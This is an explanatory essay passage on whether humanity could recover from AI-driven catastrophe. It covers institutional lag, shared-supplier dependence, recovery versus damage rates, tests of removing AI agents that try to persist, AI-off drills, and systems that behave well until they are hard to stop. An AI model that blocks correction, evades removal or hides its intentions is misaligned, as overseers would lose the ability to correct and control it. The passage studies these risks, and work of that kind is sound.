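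Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all developed safety rules and institutions as people learned about their hazards, and AI may follow the same path. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this history as a reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe, but adds that institutions can improve and still fall behind. The Singapore Consensus says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough to AI agents. Humanity has made a difficult correction before, by banning the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but the international treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning in 1974. An AI system outside human control might also try to block a correction, which the chemicals could not do.

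### Facts that would decide the question

Some of this disagreement is about measurable facts. Regulators could find out how many essential services in different countries depend on the same few AI models, data centres and suppliers. If most countries had some services that didn't depend on any of these, a global failure would probably leave enough working to help the rest recover. There would be much less reason to expect such help if nearly all essential services shared one supplier.

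Exercises could measure how quickly a region restores its services on its own, which would give planners a rough value for r. The rate of damage, d, is much harder to estimate when an adversary causes it, because the adversary would choose its targets and could change them. Researchers could at least test whether investigators can remove every copy of an AI agent from an isolated network when the agent is trying to stay. If investigators usually failed even with weak agents, quick recovery from an adversarial loss of control would look unlikely.

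Annual tests with AI switched off would help to settle the argument about gradual disempowerment. If hospitals, banks and waterworks could still meet urgent needs after ten years of heavy AI use, there would be less reason to fear irreversible dependence. Worsening results would support that fear only if organisations couldn't reverse the decline once they knew about it. It would also help to know whether governments with AI advisers reach agreements they couldn't reach before, or whether the advisers give them new reasons to keep competing.

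The value of early failures depends on how AI systems behave as they become more capable. If weaker systems attempt what stronger ones would, and people catch them, each attempt is a chance to improve the defences. If systems behave well until they are hard to stop, nearly all the failures people learn from will be accidents. A country could then become very good at recovering from accidents but have no experience with an AI system that tries to prevent its recovery.
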